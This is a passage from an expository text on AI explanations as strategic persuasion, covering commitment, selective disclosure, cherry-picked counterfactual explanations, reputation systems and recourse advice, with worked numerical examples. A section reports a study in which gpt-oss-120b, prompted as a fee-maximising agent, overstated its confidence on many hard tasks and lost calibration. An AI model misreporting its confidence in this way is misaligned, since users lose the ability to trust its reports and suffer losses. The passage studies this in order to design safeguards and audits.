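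The firm does best with commitment, although it will regret the commitment in the 250 of every 1,000 recommendations where it has to give a weak explanation. The manager does best when the firm has proof and no commitment. If the firm binds itself to a pooling policy, she loses the 0.6 she would have had from proof.

The firm also gains from binding itself only if enough users would otherwise doubt it. If more than three quarters of them are naive, it does better by making every explanation convincing, which takes no commitment. In the experiments with medical students and news headlines, people trusted explanations without knowing the policy behind them. If customers behave the same way, many firms have little to gain from binding themselves.

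### When silence gives the firm away

Silence is evidence of bad news only if sound cases come with proof. In the earlier example, the firm held only damaging facts, so its silence revealed nothing.

The user must also know that the firm has evidence. Dye began a line of work in 1985 on sellers who may have none. Suppose a bad hire costs as much as a good one brings in, so the manager accepts a recommendation only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be sound, and the firm has conclusive evidence about 30 percent of candidates. It proves that 180 of the 600 sound recommendations are sound and hides its evidence about 120 of the 400 unsound ones. The cases without disclosed evidence are then 420 sound and 400 unsound, so she accepts them all, and the firm's evidence has not improved her decisions. If the firm had evidence about 40 percent of candidates, only 360 of the 760 cases without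 disclosed evidence would be sound. She would refuse them, and acceptance would fall from 100 to 24 percent. A firm may therefore prefer its customers to think that it knows little.

A third condition concerns statements that are true but vague. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that when the user has a limited number of actions, the sender need not reveal everything in every equilibrium. Its main condition is that, in every state, the sender does at least as well as it would if the user knew the state. A commitment outcome in which each state leads to one definite action can then arise without commitment. The graded hiring example meets this condition. For every score above 0.6, the firm truthfully says that "the score is above 0.6", and the manager works out an average of 0.8 and accepts. Only the rule against lying binds the firm, yet acceptance is 40 percent, the same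 as with commitment, and the manager gets nothing.

The user can defend herself by reading every vague statement as the worst case it allows. If she treats "above 0.6" as 0.6, she refuses, and the firm has to state the exact score whenever it is 0.8 or more. Acceptance then falls to 20 percent, and she gets her full 0.10 per recommendation. Both outcomes are equilibria, so which one occurs depends on how the user reads vague statements. The two-state example does not meet the condition, because the firm's best policy randomly treats some unsound cases differently from others. If a vague statement won acceptance for some unsound cases, the firm could use it for all of them.

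### What explanation providers can vary

Real developers have more freedom than a rule against lying suggests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines explanations that a separate algorithm computes after a system has made its decision. One such algorithm, LIME, fits a simple model to the system's outputs for inputs similar to the case being explained, and another, SHAP, divides the prediction among the features. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have reversed the decision.

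Bordt and colleagues separate cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank that has refused a loan and expects the applicant to contest it. In an adversarial setting, the provider can steer the result by choosing the explanation algorithm, its parameters (such as how many points LIME samples and how wide an area they cover), and the reference data that SHAP uses for comparison. It also builds the model, and with it the decision boundary that every counterfactual has to cross. Since a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision, nobody can show that the provider's choices were wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot serve the law's aims where interests conflict.

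Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, showed that a provider can choose among very different explanations of the same decision. They ran ten counterfactual methods on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method found no explanation. The other nine gave technically correct explanations, but one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while another changed all 14 features, including sex. A provider can switch methods, change a method's parameters, or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until it returns an explanation the provider likes. They list profit among the motives, along with avoiding liability and acting on the provider's own beliefs. A bank that earns money from accounts, for example, would have an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that changes only the bank account.

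Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the first proof of a conjecture that useful explanations of single decisions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex models. The proof holds even if the explanations are computed perfectly and the provider has the best intentions. So if a model is complex enough, a provider can keep its promise to use a standard method faithfully and still tell the user nothing she can act on.

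Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether an auditor could detect a provider choosing explanations selectively. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the provider's own procedure. In one example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 on a temporary contract. The lender's rule is to report the change that involves the fewest features, which is to earn €28,000 and be a man. The lender would rather tell her to earn €26,000 on a permanent contract at the age of 31. It can justify this by announcing a different rule afterwards, such as the smallest overall distance between the applicant and the altered case. On a standard scaling, the lender's preferred explanation then ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044.

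Distance is a reasonable criterion, so an auditor who sees only the announced rule has no grounds to object. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors had very limited ability to detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary choices within the procedure often changed the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did. They recommend restricting the procedure in advance over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

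### Showing the best of several attempts

A provider can rerun an algorithm and report only the genuine result it likes, without the user knowing how many results it had. Arieli and Stewart (2026) model this in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. A sender privately designs and runs some number of tests, then shows any of the results or none, but cannot fake one. The receiver knows neither how many tests the sender could run nor what it left out. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can still get everything it would get with full commitment, as long as it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response bad enough for the sender to punish unexpected disclosures. The second condition always holds when the sender cares only about being accepted.

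The method is simple for such a sender. It repeats one test as often as it can and shows the best result. The test must be stricter than the commitment policy, to make up for the repetition. For the hiring firm, suppose every sound recommendation passes the test, and the firm shows a pass if it gets at least one:

| Number of runs | Unsound recommendations that pass a single run | What one pass would mean at face value | What it means given the repetition |
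|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 80% sound | 80% sound |
| 2 | 20.9% | 88% sound | 80% sound |
| 10 | 4.6% | 97% sound | 80% sound |

Acceptance is 75 percent in every row. Even a test that wrongly passes fewer than one in twenty unsound recommendations in a single try lets through as many after ten tries as the original policy did. The same calculation works with averages when the manager knows only the likely range of the number of runs.

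The result depends on the firm always being able to run a test. If it sometimes cannot, it must stay silent about some sound recommendations, and the manager has to refuse whenever it is silent, or the firm would always be silent. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender that cares only about the receiver's action then reaches its full commitment payoff only if the commitment policy already leads to refusal often enough in every state. The hiring policy never leads the manager to refuse a sound recommendation, so any chance of having no test lowers the firm's payoff. The loss is modest. If the firm has no test in 5 percent of cases, it can still win 71 percent of all cases.

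Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a firm that commits to one public test but can run more in secret. Their example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance and may run others after approval. In a yes-or-no decision, the hidden tests need not hurt the firm. The manager accepts once her posterior is 0.8, so the firm gains nothing from further good news. The recommendations she refuses have all been proven unsound, so no further test can get them accepted.

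Hidden tests do hurt the firm when the user has a middle option. Suppose the public test leaves the manager one third sure that a candidate is good, which is just enough for an interview, and she hires outright at two thirds. The firm earns 2 for an interview and 3 for a hire. Half of all firms can secretly run a second test that shows for certain whether the candidate is good, and she cannot tell which ones. Those that can will show her the second result whenever it is good. Out of 300 such candidates, 100 are good, and 50 of those come with proof. Only 50 of the other 250 are good, so she stops interviewing them.

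Dai and colleagues prove that enough uncertainty about the number of hidden tests keeps the firm strictly below its commitment payoff in cases like this. If she knows the number, the firm can reach that payoff by running all its tests and showing every result, with uninformative tests making up the rest of the number. If she thinks the number could be arbitrarily large, there is also an equilibrium in which she assumes the worst about anything left unsettled and the firm reveals everything.

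### Policies that hold only some of the time

A company may publish a policy that its staff or software sometimes overrides. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses this case with the same set-up as the students' laboratory game, in which the announced policy holds with a known probability and the sender otherwise chooses the message freely. A probability of 1 is full commitment and 0 is cheap talk.

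As in that game, the hiring firm's best plan is to announce a stricter policy and cheat whenever it can. If the policy holds in 80 percent of cases, the firm promises to give the convincing explanation for only 22 percent of unsound recommendations. Cheating brings the number of unsound recommendations that get this explanation back to 150, and acceptance stays at 75 percent. If the policy holds in 62.5 percent of cases, the firm has to announce full disclosure, and cheating alone produces the 150. Below that figure, even a promise of full disclosure leaves her posterior under 0.8, and acceptance drops from 75 percent to zero. An auditor who read only the announced policy would therefore rate a less reliable firm as more honest.

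The manager gets nothing at any of these levels, but less commitment can help a user with more options. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a national leader who wants a company to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The company invests 2 if it is at least three quarters sure that the economy is good, 0 if it is at least three quarters sure that it is bad, and 1 in between. Without a report, it thinks the two are equally likely. If the bank always reports as announced, the best report for the leader raises average investment from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the company's profit unchanged at 0.25. If the bank resists pressure only two thirds of the time, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to make good news believable. Investment then averages 1.33, and the company's profit rises to 0.33.

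A small chance of interference with the sender's commitment rarely lowers its payoff by much. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that for almost all receiver payoffs, a sender that cares only about the receiver's action gets nearly its full commitment payoff in every equilibrium when interference is unlikely enough.

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, assume that the receiver cannot observe how the sender chooses its messages but can see how often each one appears, as with a university's published grade distribution. The sender can therefore tamper with its messages only if the totals stay the same. If the sender gains the same amount from every acceptance, it gains nothing by tampering, so every policy is credible. The hiring firm could promise 750 convincing explanations in every 1,000 and would have no reason to switch which cases receive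 them.

That changes if the firm prefers bad matches. Lin and Liu's example is a used-car dealer with the same numbers as the courtroom example, so with commitment he would pass 60 percent of his cars. But the dealer loses less by selling a bad car than a good one, so he can pass only bad cars and keep the good ones without changing the 60 percent total. Buyers expect this, so no car sells. A recruiter that charges again to replace failed hires has the same incentive. It could give convincing explanations for all 400 unsound recommendations and 350 sound ones, and a manager who trusted the count would lose 1.25 per recommendation. A school that prefers to place its good students has no reason to do this, so its grades are credible.

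Indifference is also a weak safeguard, because a firm that earns the same fee either way could save the cost of checking by handing out its 750 convincing explanations at random. The totals would look right, but the manager would lose 0.75 per recommendation.

### Evidence of commitment that a user could ask for

If the user can get proof about the individual case, she should prefer it to proof about the policy, because a firm can follow a published pooling policy exactly and still leave her no better off than without an explanation. For many AI explanations, though, people can check only the policy. The evidence she needs then depends on how the firm could depart from that policy.

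A published method is of little use unless it includes the rule for choosing among explanations and is dated before the case. Without the date, the lender in the counterfactual example can pick its rule after seeing the candidate explanations. The method should also include the parameters, the reference data, and any random seed. A language model that writes new reasons each time has no scoring rule to publish, but its developer could state the model version, the instructions, and how many drafts it generates for each explanation it shows. The number of drafts matters for the same reason as the number of tests.

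*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a customer check some of this without seeing the model. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights and the explanation settings without revealing them. With each explanation, it sends a mathematical proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. A random number from the customer, combined with one the provider committed to earlier, determines which points LIME samples. The provider therefore cannot rerun LIME until it gets an explanation it prefers, substitute a different model, or change the settings for particular customers.

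Yadav and colleagues tested small neural networks and random forests on three standard datasets. Each proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The method is still far from feasible for language models. The proof also cannot show that LIME is informative about the model, or rule out that the provider chose the settings for their persuasive effect before committing to them.

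Logs cover what happens after publication, including overrides. If the hiring firm quietly raised the share of unsound recommendations that get a convincing explanation from 37.5 to 50 percent, a log of 1,000 cases would contain about 800 convincing explanations instead of 750, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 30. The auditor can count these explanations without knowing which recommendations were sound. To catch a firm that keeps the totals the same but changes which recommendations get convincing explanations, she also needs outcomes, which takes longer. She would have to check about 400 accepted recommendations to notice that 75 percent were sound instead of 80 percent.

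Someone also has to enforce the logging. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that sponsors met the one-year deadline for only about 41 percent of the 4,209 clinical trials whose results they had to submit to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019. A voluntary register of AI explanations would probably do worse, and the entries an auditor most needs are the most likely to be missing.

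## Relying on reputation to keep explanations informative

When nobody enforces a published policy, a firm may still keep to it because it wants the user's future business. Suppose the hiring firm cannot commit to a policy, and the manager uses its tool repeatedly. She follows convincing explanations until she catches one that supported an unsound recommendation, and after that she rejects every recommendation.

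### How patient an honest firm has to be

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm puts on the next case relative to the current one. It is lower if the firm discounts later income heavily or if the manager may soon stop hiring. An honest firm earns a fee on the 60 percent of recommendations that are sound, so its future income is worth this many fees today:

0.6δ + 0.6δ² + 0.6δ³ + … = 0.6δ / (1 − δ)

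When a recommendation is unsound, the firm can earn one extra fee by giving a false explanation. If the manager always finds out, the firm then loses all of that future income. Honesty is at least as profitable as lying if 0.6δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which gives δ ≥ 1/1.6 = 0.625.

If she detects only a share *q* of false explanations, the firm loses its future income only with probability *q*. The condition becomes

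q × 0.6δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 0.6q)

| False explanations she detects | Lowest weight at which honesty pays | Future cases this weight is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.625 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 16.7 |

The last column is δ/(1 − δ), the number of future cases after discounting. The condition multiplies this number by the detection rate, so a fall in detection from 100 to 25 percent weakens the firm's incentive exactly as much as losing three quarters of its future business. Users can often raise the detection rate by checking more of the firm's claims, but they can rarely make the firm more patient.

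Hiring mistakes also take time to show. A firm that has lied once and expects the manager to find out has no reason to be honest until she does, so it will make every explanation convincing. If she always finds out, but only in time for the tenth case after the lie, honesty requires a weight of at least 0.92.

Sharing experience has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 managers use the tool for one case each per period. Each manager catches a quarter of the false explanations she receives, and all of them stop using the tool if any of them catches one. If the firm lies in all 40 or so unsound cases, it gains 40 fees but almost certainly loses a future income of 60 fees per period. Honesty therefore becomes more profitable at a weight of about 0.4 instead of 0.87.

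The manager's refusal can be temporary. At a weight of 0.95, ignoring the firm for two cases after each detected lie is enough if she detects every lie, and nine cases are enough if she detects a quarter of them. She loses nothing by ignoring the firm, because a firm that expects refusal whatever it says has no reason to be honest during that time.

### When repetition can replace commitment

The firm earns 0.6 fees per recommendation if it is honest, and would earn 0.75 under the policy it would choose if it could commit. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask whether a patient firm could make up the difference through reputation alone. In their model, a long-lived sender meets a new receiver each round. The receiver sees a public record of past messages and what turned out to be true, and cares only about her own decision. They prove that a patient sender can match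 the average payoff of a sender with commitment only if the record contains no errors and the best policy under commitment never randomizes.

The hiring firm's best policy is to randomize in unsound cases, giving the convincing explanation in 37.5 percent of them and the weak explanation in the rest. Without commitment, the firm will do this only if a false explanation loses it as much future business as it brings in today. The 150 false explanations in every 1,000 cases then add nothing to its income, which returns to 0.6. The firm would earn the same by being honest, and the manager would be better off.

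Errors in the record reduce even an honest firm's income. Suppose 10 percent of reviews are wrong, so that some good hires get bad reviews. A lie then leads to a bad review only 90 percent of the time, and each bad review must cost the firm 1/0.9, or 1.11 fees, to deter lying. An honest firm also bears this cost after 10 percent of its sound recommendations, which reduces its income from 0.6 to 0.53. If 25 percent of reviews are wrong, its income falls to 0.4, a third less than it would earn without errors. If some lies go undetected, a firm must be more patient to stay honest, but an honest firm loses no income.

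In the graded version of the example, the firm has only a confidence score, and its best policy is a fixed rule to give the convincing explanation for every score above 0.6. Reputation could support this rule if users later learned each score, but they usually learn only whether the hire worked out. When a hire fails, they can't tell whether the score was 0.7, where the policy allows the convincing explanation, or 0.5, where it forbids it. Even if the firm published the scores afterwards, reputation would support a policy that leaves the manager with no gain, because the fear of losing business holds a firm to whatever policy its users expect, whether or not it is good for them.

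### Platforms that rate or suspend the firm

Best and Quigley show that a third party can do better by publishing less. Their *review aggregator* rates the sender only as good or bad. After many rounds with a good rating, the aggregator runs a statistical test that compares the sender's messages with what turned out to be true. If the sender passes, it keeps the good rating. If it fails, it gets a bad rating for a fixed number of rounds, during which receivers ignore it. Errors in individual reviews average out over a long period, so a sender that behaves as expected is almost never punished for lies it did not tell.

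Receivers must not know when the next test is due. If the test allowed 150 false explanations per 1,000 cases, a firm that prefers income now to income later would use up its allowance early, and a manager who knew that a new period had just begun would refuse. If she doesn't know how far into the period she is, she can respond only to the average rate of false explanations.

In the published version of *Persuasion for the Long Run*, which appeared in 2024, they prove that coarse summary statistics can support, at no cost, any pattern of communication that the sender prefers to cheap talk. For the hiring tool, that includes both full honesty and the 37.5 percent policy, so the aggregator's pass mark decides who gains:

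| Share of accepted recommendations that must be sound | Firm's fees per recommendation | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A marketplace that takes a commission on each sale would prefer the first row, and a consumer organisation would prefer the last.

The strongest evidence on this idea comes from finance. In 2002, an American self-regulatory body for securities dealers required brokerages to publish the distribution of their recommendations. Best and Quigley cite studies finding that "buy" recommendations then fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total and that share prices responded more strongly to them. They regard this as broadly in line with their model. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the industry at the time may have contributed.

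A platform can also control what a seller knows about the platform's users. In *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2024), the seller knows whether its product is good, and the platform knows how cautious each user is. The platform chooses what to tell the seller about users to help them do well on average.

Suppose 16 of 100 managers lose 4 from a bad hire, as before, and the other 84 lose only 1.5, so they accept everything even without an explanation. If the firm can't tell them apart, it makes every explanation convincing. It earns 84 fees per 100 cases, compared with 75 under the 37.5 percent policy, and no manager gains anything. The platform can instead put the 16 cautious managers in a group with 48 of the others and tell the firm only who is in which group. In the mixed group, the 37.5 percent policy persuades managers in 75 percent of 64 cases.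 That earns the firm 48 fees, the same as persuading only the 48 trusting managers every time, so it is willing to use the more careful policy. Those 48 managers then gain 0.375 per recommendation, and the firm still earns 84 fees in total.

In the repeated version, the platform also requires the seller to tell the truth about some groups of users and suspends it permanently if it does not. How much truth the platform can demand depends on what a suspended seller can earn elsewhere. In the hiring example, if every lie is detected, a firm with no other outlet is honest at a weight of 0.625. If it could still earn 0.3 fees per recommendation on another platform, the weight would have to be at least 0.77. Arieli and colleagues also find that as the seller becomes less patient, the platform's best policy becomes less effective and discriminates more between users. Their platform can find out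 after a sale whether the product was good, for example from reviews or returns. A platform for AI advice would struggle to do this where a bad recommendation is hard to tell from bad luck.

### Scores that miss undetected lies

Real ratings are usually built from whatever complaints happen to arrive. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller with a public honesty score that only two kinds of event can move. Admitting that a product is bad raises the score, and a lie that somebody detects lowers it. An undetected lie leaves it unchanged. If the seller lies about a share *u* of bad products and buyers detect a share γ of those lies, the score settles at

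(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

Suppose the hiring firm gives false explanations for 37.5 percent of unsound recommendations and managers detect a quarter of them. In every 1,000 cases, the firm admits that 250 recommendations are unsound and lies about 150, and managers catch about 38 of the lies. The score is 250 out of 288, or 87 percent, although the firm was honest about only 62.5 percent of unsound recommendations. Arcaklioglu and Eksin call this gap the credibility premium. At this detection rate, the premium is largest when the firm lies about two thirds of unsound recommendations, which makes the score twice the honesty rate.

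A manager who takes the score at face value accepts recommendations as long as the score is at least 62.5 percent, because an accurate score of 62.5 percent would mean that the convincing explanation is right 80 percent of the time. By the formula, the firm can lie about 71 percent of unsound recommendations and keep that score. The manager then accepts 882 of every 1,000 recommendations, of which only 68 percent are sound, and loses 0.53 per recommendation. A manager who knew the detection rate could work backwards from the score to the true rate of lying, and she would refuse the recommendations.

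Arcaklioglu and Eksin compare these two kinds of buyer in their own model, where buyers differ in how much risk they accept. When 30 percent of products are good and 30 percent of lies are detected, the seller makes a sale in 42 percent of periods if buyers trust the score and in 30 percent if they correct it. Against buyers who correct the score, the seller can do no better than always being honest or always lying, so it gains nothing by managing the score. They assume rather than derive that the other buyers take the score at face value, so the result shows the effect of that trust but not how common it is.

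In the basic model, a seller who repeatedly builds up a good score and then exploits it does no better than one who holds the score at its best level. Extra lies reduce the seller's credibility, which the seller must later earn back by giving up sales, and when the score adjusts slowly the gains and losses cancel. In simulations, cycles are more profitable when demand is seasonal, since the seller can build credibility in the quiet months and use it in the busy ones.

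### When a failure does not prove a lie

The models so far leave out two features of many AI tools. A user often learns whether advice was good only if she follows it, and a good recommendation sometimes fails anyway. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models both. An AI agent, the designer, receives a series of tasks and privately knows its chance of success on each. It reports high or low confidence, and the user either delegates the task for a fee or does it herself. The agent earns the fee even if it fails.

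The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or its ability, which determines how often its tasks are easy. An honest agent always reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees.

In the experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to the user, doing it herself takes effort worth 0.5, and the fee is 0.1. The agent succeeds on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones. Delegating an easy task therefore gives her 0.25 more than doing it herself, and delegating a hard one gives her 0.45 less. She should delegate after a high report only if high reports come from at least 1.8 easy tasks for every hard one. Tasks are easy 80 percent of the time for an able agent and 20 percent of the time for a less able one.

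A single report can raise the user's belief that the agent is honest and lower her belief that it is able. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not, and she expects strategic agents always to report high confidence. A low report then proves that the agent is honest, but the chance that it is able falls from 50 to 20 percent. The agent can also control what she learns, because after a low report she does the task herself and never sees whether the agent would have failed.

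Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds. In the last round, a strategic agent has no reason to protect its reputation, so it reports high confidence whenever that wins the fee. In the first round its reputation still matters, but they prove that honest reporting is still not an equilibrium. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15 percent of the time. A false report would then not hurt the agent's reputation, so a strategic agent would make one. In the hiring example, by contrast, sound recommendations never fail, so a failure proves that the explanation was false.

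In Best and Quigley's model, sellers can be honest despite misleading reviews because customers ignore a seller after a bad review, even when they believe the seller was honest. Arghal and colleagues rule out such punishments by assuming that the user and the agent never end in a final round that is worse for both than another possible one. That assumption seems reasonable for a single user who wants her next task done, but less so for a marketplace with a fixed suspension rule.

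How much a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. Arghal and colleagues distinguish three regions, assuming the user delegates only after a high report.

In the *robust* region, the user would keep trusting the agent even after a failure. With the experiment's numbers, this holds if she starts out 90 percent sure that the agent is honest and 50 percent sure that it is able. If strategic agents always bluff, a failure lowers her belief in the agent's honesty to 57 percent, but she still delegates after the next high report. A strategic agent therefore bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

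In the *fragile* region, she stops trusting the agent after a failure but not after a success. If she starts at 50 percent on both questions, a failure lowers her belief in the agent's honesty to 13 percent. Bluffing on a hard task earns the agent the current fee but loses it the next one with probability 0.85. If δ now denotes the weight on the first round and 1 − δ the weight on the second, bluffing every time pays when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ must be above about 0.46.

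Even a more patient agent bluffs some of the time, on 65 percent of hard tasks in this example. If strategic agents bluffed less, a low report would be weaker evidence of honesty, and the user would give more weight to what it suggests about ability. She would then refuse to delegate in the next round as well, and the agent would gain nothing by admitting that a task was hard.

In the *exposed* region, if she delegates after a high report, she stops trusting the agent whether it succeeds or fails. The agent then bluffs on every hard task if the first fee matters more to it than the second, and on some hard tasks otherwise. With the experiment's numbers, this region covers only a narrow range of possible beliefs.

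The more the user believes the agent is honest, therefore, the less she learns from a failure and the more freely a strategic agent can bluff. Arghal and colleagues also find equilibria in which the agent hides easy tasks by reporting low confidence. These require the user to think the agent is probably not honest. They also require the agent to overstate its confidence on hard tasks, so that the user in effect interprets the reports in reverse.

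### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, play the strategic agent. They told it the rules, the user's current beliefs, the weight on each round and whether its chance of success was 85 or 15 percent. For each of 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, they asked for 20 reports on each kind of task. All but one of the 4,000 answers were valid.

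The model reported high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks and on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72 percent, apparently because it misjudged the user. When a rational user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the probability at 68 percent on average. In the robust region, it also expected less than half of the next fee, although a failure could not have cost it that fee. Its choices were consistent with its own estimates, since it chose the report with the higher stated payoff 95 percent of the time when the two payoffs differed.

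The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that it should maximise its payoff and that its reports need not match the truth. The 56 percent therefore measures how the model plays when instructed to earn fees, not how often it would mislead users in ordinary use. The rate also depends on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56 percent in the main result to 86 percent across the five versions for which the researchers report rates.

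A second test used 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the model had to judge its own chance of being right. Each question appeared once on its own and once inside the game, in some cases repeatedly, which gave 1,088 pairs of answers:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
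| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence on right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |

The gap doubled, but more than three fifths of the increase came from a fall in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. They tried a shorter prompt, a higher output limit and an instruction that did not ask for reasoning, and accuracy fell each time. The incentive to win the fee explains at most the 0.035 rise in stated confidence. The last row is more worrying for users, because the model's confidence became a much weaker guide to which answers were right. In the game, 56 percent of its confidence reports were exactly 1.0.

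The estimate of harm combines the reports from the first test with a user whose choices are calculated, so no people took part. A naive user loses 68 percent of what she would gain from delegating to an honest agent. A sophisticated user can avoid some of this loss by refusing to delegate when high reports are too unreliable, but 71 percent of it remains because she can no longer tell from a high report which tasks are easy. That remainder is about 48 percent of the possible gains. The unavoidable share of the loss rises with the user's trust, from 59 percent when she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent is honest to 95 percent when she thinks there is a 90 percent chance.

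These figures depend on several assumptions. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that the agent always bluffs in the second, where two thirds of the naive user's loss occurs. They also used the able agent's reports for less able agents. When they gave the model the less able role in 20 of the combinations, it bluffed about 11 percentage points less, so the calculation somewhat overstates the loss. All the reports came from one model, which was well behind the strongest systems when the paper appeared.

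Greater ability among agents reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. If every agent were strategic, a naive user would do better without the agent unless at least 64 percent of agents were able. Even if all of them were able, she would lose 36 percent of the possible gains. When more than 73 percent of strategic agents are able, a user who knows how often they bluff but underestimates their ability does worse than the naive user, because she refuses tasks that they would have done well.

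Reputation is weak in this game partly because the agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Paying only for success would not be enough, since a bluff on a hard task would still earn the fee 15 percent of the time and cost the agent nothing otherwise. If the agent also had to pay the user more than 18 percent of the fee whenever it failed a task it had reported as easy, bluffing would lose money on average, even in a single round.

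## Designing recourse explanations for people affected by a decision

With recourse, the user is the person the system judges, unlike the manager in the hiring example, who uses explanations to judge other people. The state this person cannot see is the rule the system applies to them. When a lender recommends a change, for example, a loan applicant has to decide whether it is worth the trouble without knowing how the lender scores applications.

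### Advice about a rule that stays secret

In the model by Harris and colleagues, a bank and an applicant start with the same prior over the rules the bank might use. Both may expect, for example, that missed payments will count heavily. The bank announces what advice it will give under each possible rule, and only then trains the rule on its data. It recommends an action to the applicant, who revises her beliefs and chooses what to do. The bank then applies the rule to her new features. It cannot adjust the rule to suit its advice, perhaps because one department sets the rule and another advises applicants.

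Suppose a bank approves only applicants with a credit score of at least 670, and paying off some debt would raise an applicant's score by 40 points. Paying would get someone with a score of 650 approved, but someone with 600 would still be rejected, and someone with 700 would be approved anyway. Each applicant knows her own score but not the minimum, so she can't tell which case is hers. The bank wants her to pay in all three cases.

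Approval is worth 1 to her in the model and refusal −1, so paying gains her 2 when it decides the outcome and nothing otherwise. Let the payment cost her 1, and let the probability that it decides the outcome be 0.3. Without advice she doesn't pay, because 0.3 × 2 is less than 1. Under full disclosure she pays in 30 percent of cases. The bank does best by advising her to pay in all of those cases and in a share *q* of the others. The obedience condition limits *q*:

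0.3 × (2 − 1) − 0.7q × 1 ≥ 0, which gives q ≤ 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43

The bank therefore recommends paying in 60 percent of cases (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.6), and she follows the advice. The numbers are the same as in the courtroom example, with needless payments in place of wrongful convictions.

More generally, if paying costs *c* and decides the outcome with probability π, the bank can get her to pay in a share 2π/*c* of cases, or in every case if 2π/*c* is above 1. Harris and colleagues use this to prove that the bank's advantage can be almost as large as the scale allows. If paying costs 0.02 and decides the outcome in just under 1 percent of cases, she pays in 99 percent of cases when she gets the bank's advice. She would pay in about 1 percent if the bank disclosed everything, and in none if it said nothing.

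The result requires the bank to keep to its policy after it has trained the rule, when it would rather advise everyone to pay.

### Better off than with what

Harris and colleagues conclude that the bank's best advice never leaves either side worse off on average. This holds for the bank against both alternatives, since it could always choose silence or full disclosure instead. For the applicant it holds only against silence:

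| | Pays, if paying costs 1 | Her gain | Pays, if paying costs 0.5 | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.10 |
| The bank's best advice | 60% | 0 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.45 |

Like the hiring manager, she can always ignore the advice, so she cannot do worse with it than without it. At a cost of 1, she gains 1 from half of the payments and loses 1 on the other half. At a cost of 0.5, she would pay without any advice, so the bank tells her nothing useful, and she loses 0.35 compared with knowing the rule.

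The average is also taken over the rules that the bank might have trained. In the hiring example, sound and unsound recommendations reach the same manager, so her gains offset her losses. Here the bank trains one rule, so paying helps either all applicants with the same features or none of them. If the actual minimum is 750, paying cannot help anyone with a score of 650. The bank still advises about 43 percent of them to pay, and each of those applicants loses 1. The guarantee has some value for an applicant who deals with many lenders, but little for one whose only lender has already trained its rule.

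### Computing the advice

A real rule weighs many features, and there are infinitely many possible weightings. Harris and colleagues make the problem finite by grouping rules that are equivalent for the applicant, meaning that the difference in her payoff between any two actions is the same under every rule in the group. In the one-action case, "paying cannot help" and "paying is unnecessary" belong to the same group, because in both she gains nothing by paying and loses the cost. The bank then solves the same kind of linear programme as for the hiring tool, with groups of rules in place of states.

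The number of groups roughly doubles with each feature that an applicant can improve, so there can be about a thousand groups with ten such features and more than a million with twenty. To avoid listing every group, Harris and colleagues adapt the sampling method of Dughmi and Xu. The bank draws a sample of rules from the prior, inserts its actual rule at a random position, solves the programme for the sample alone and gives the advice that the solution assigns to the actual rule. The sample size depends on the number of actions and the desired precision, but not on the number of features. With five actions, a margin of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their formula gives 1,390 rules.

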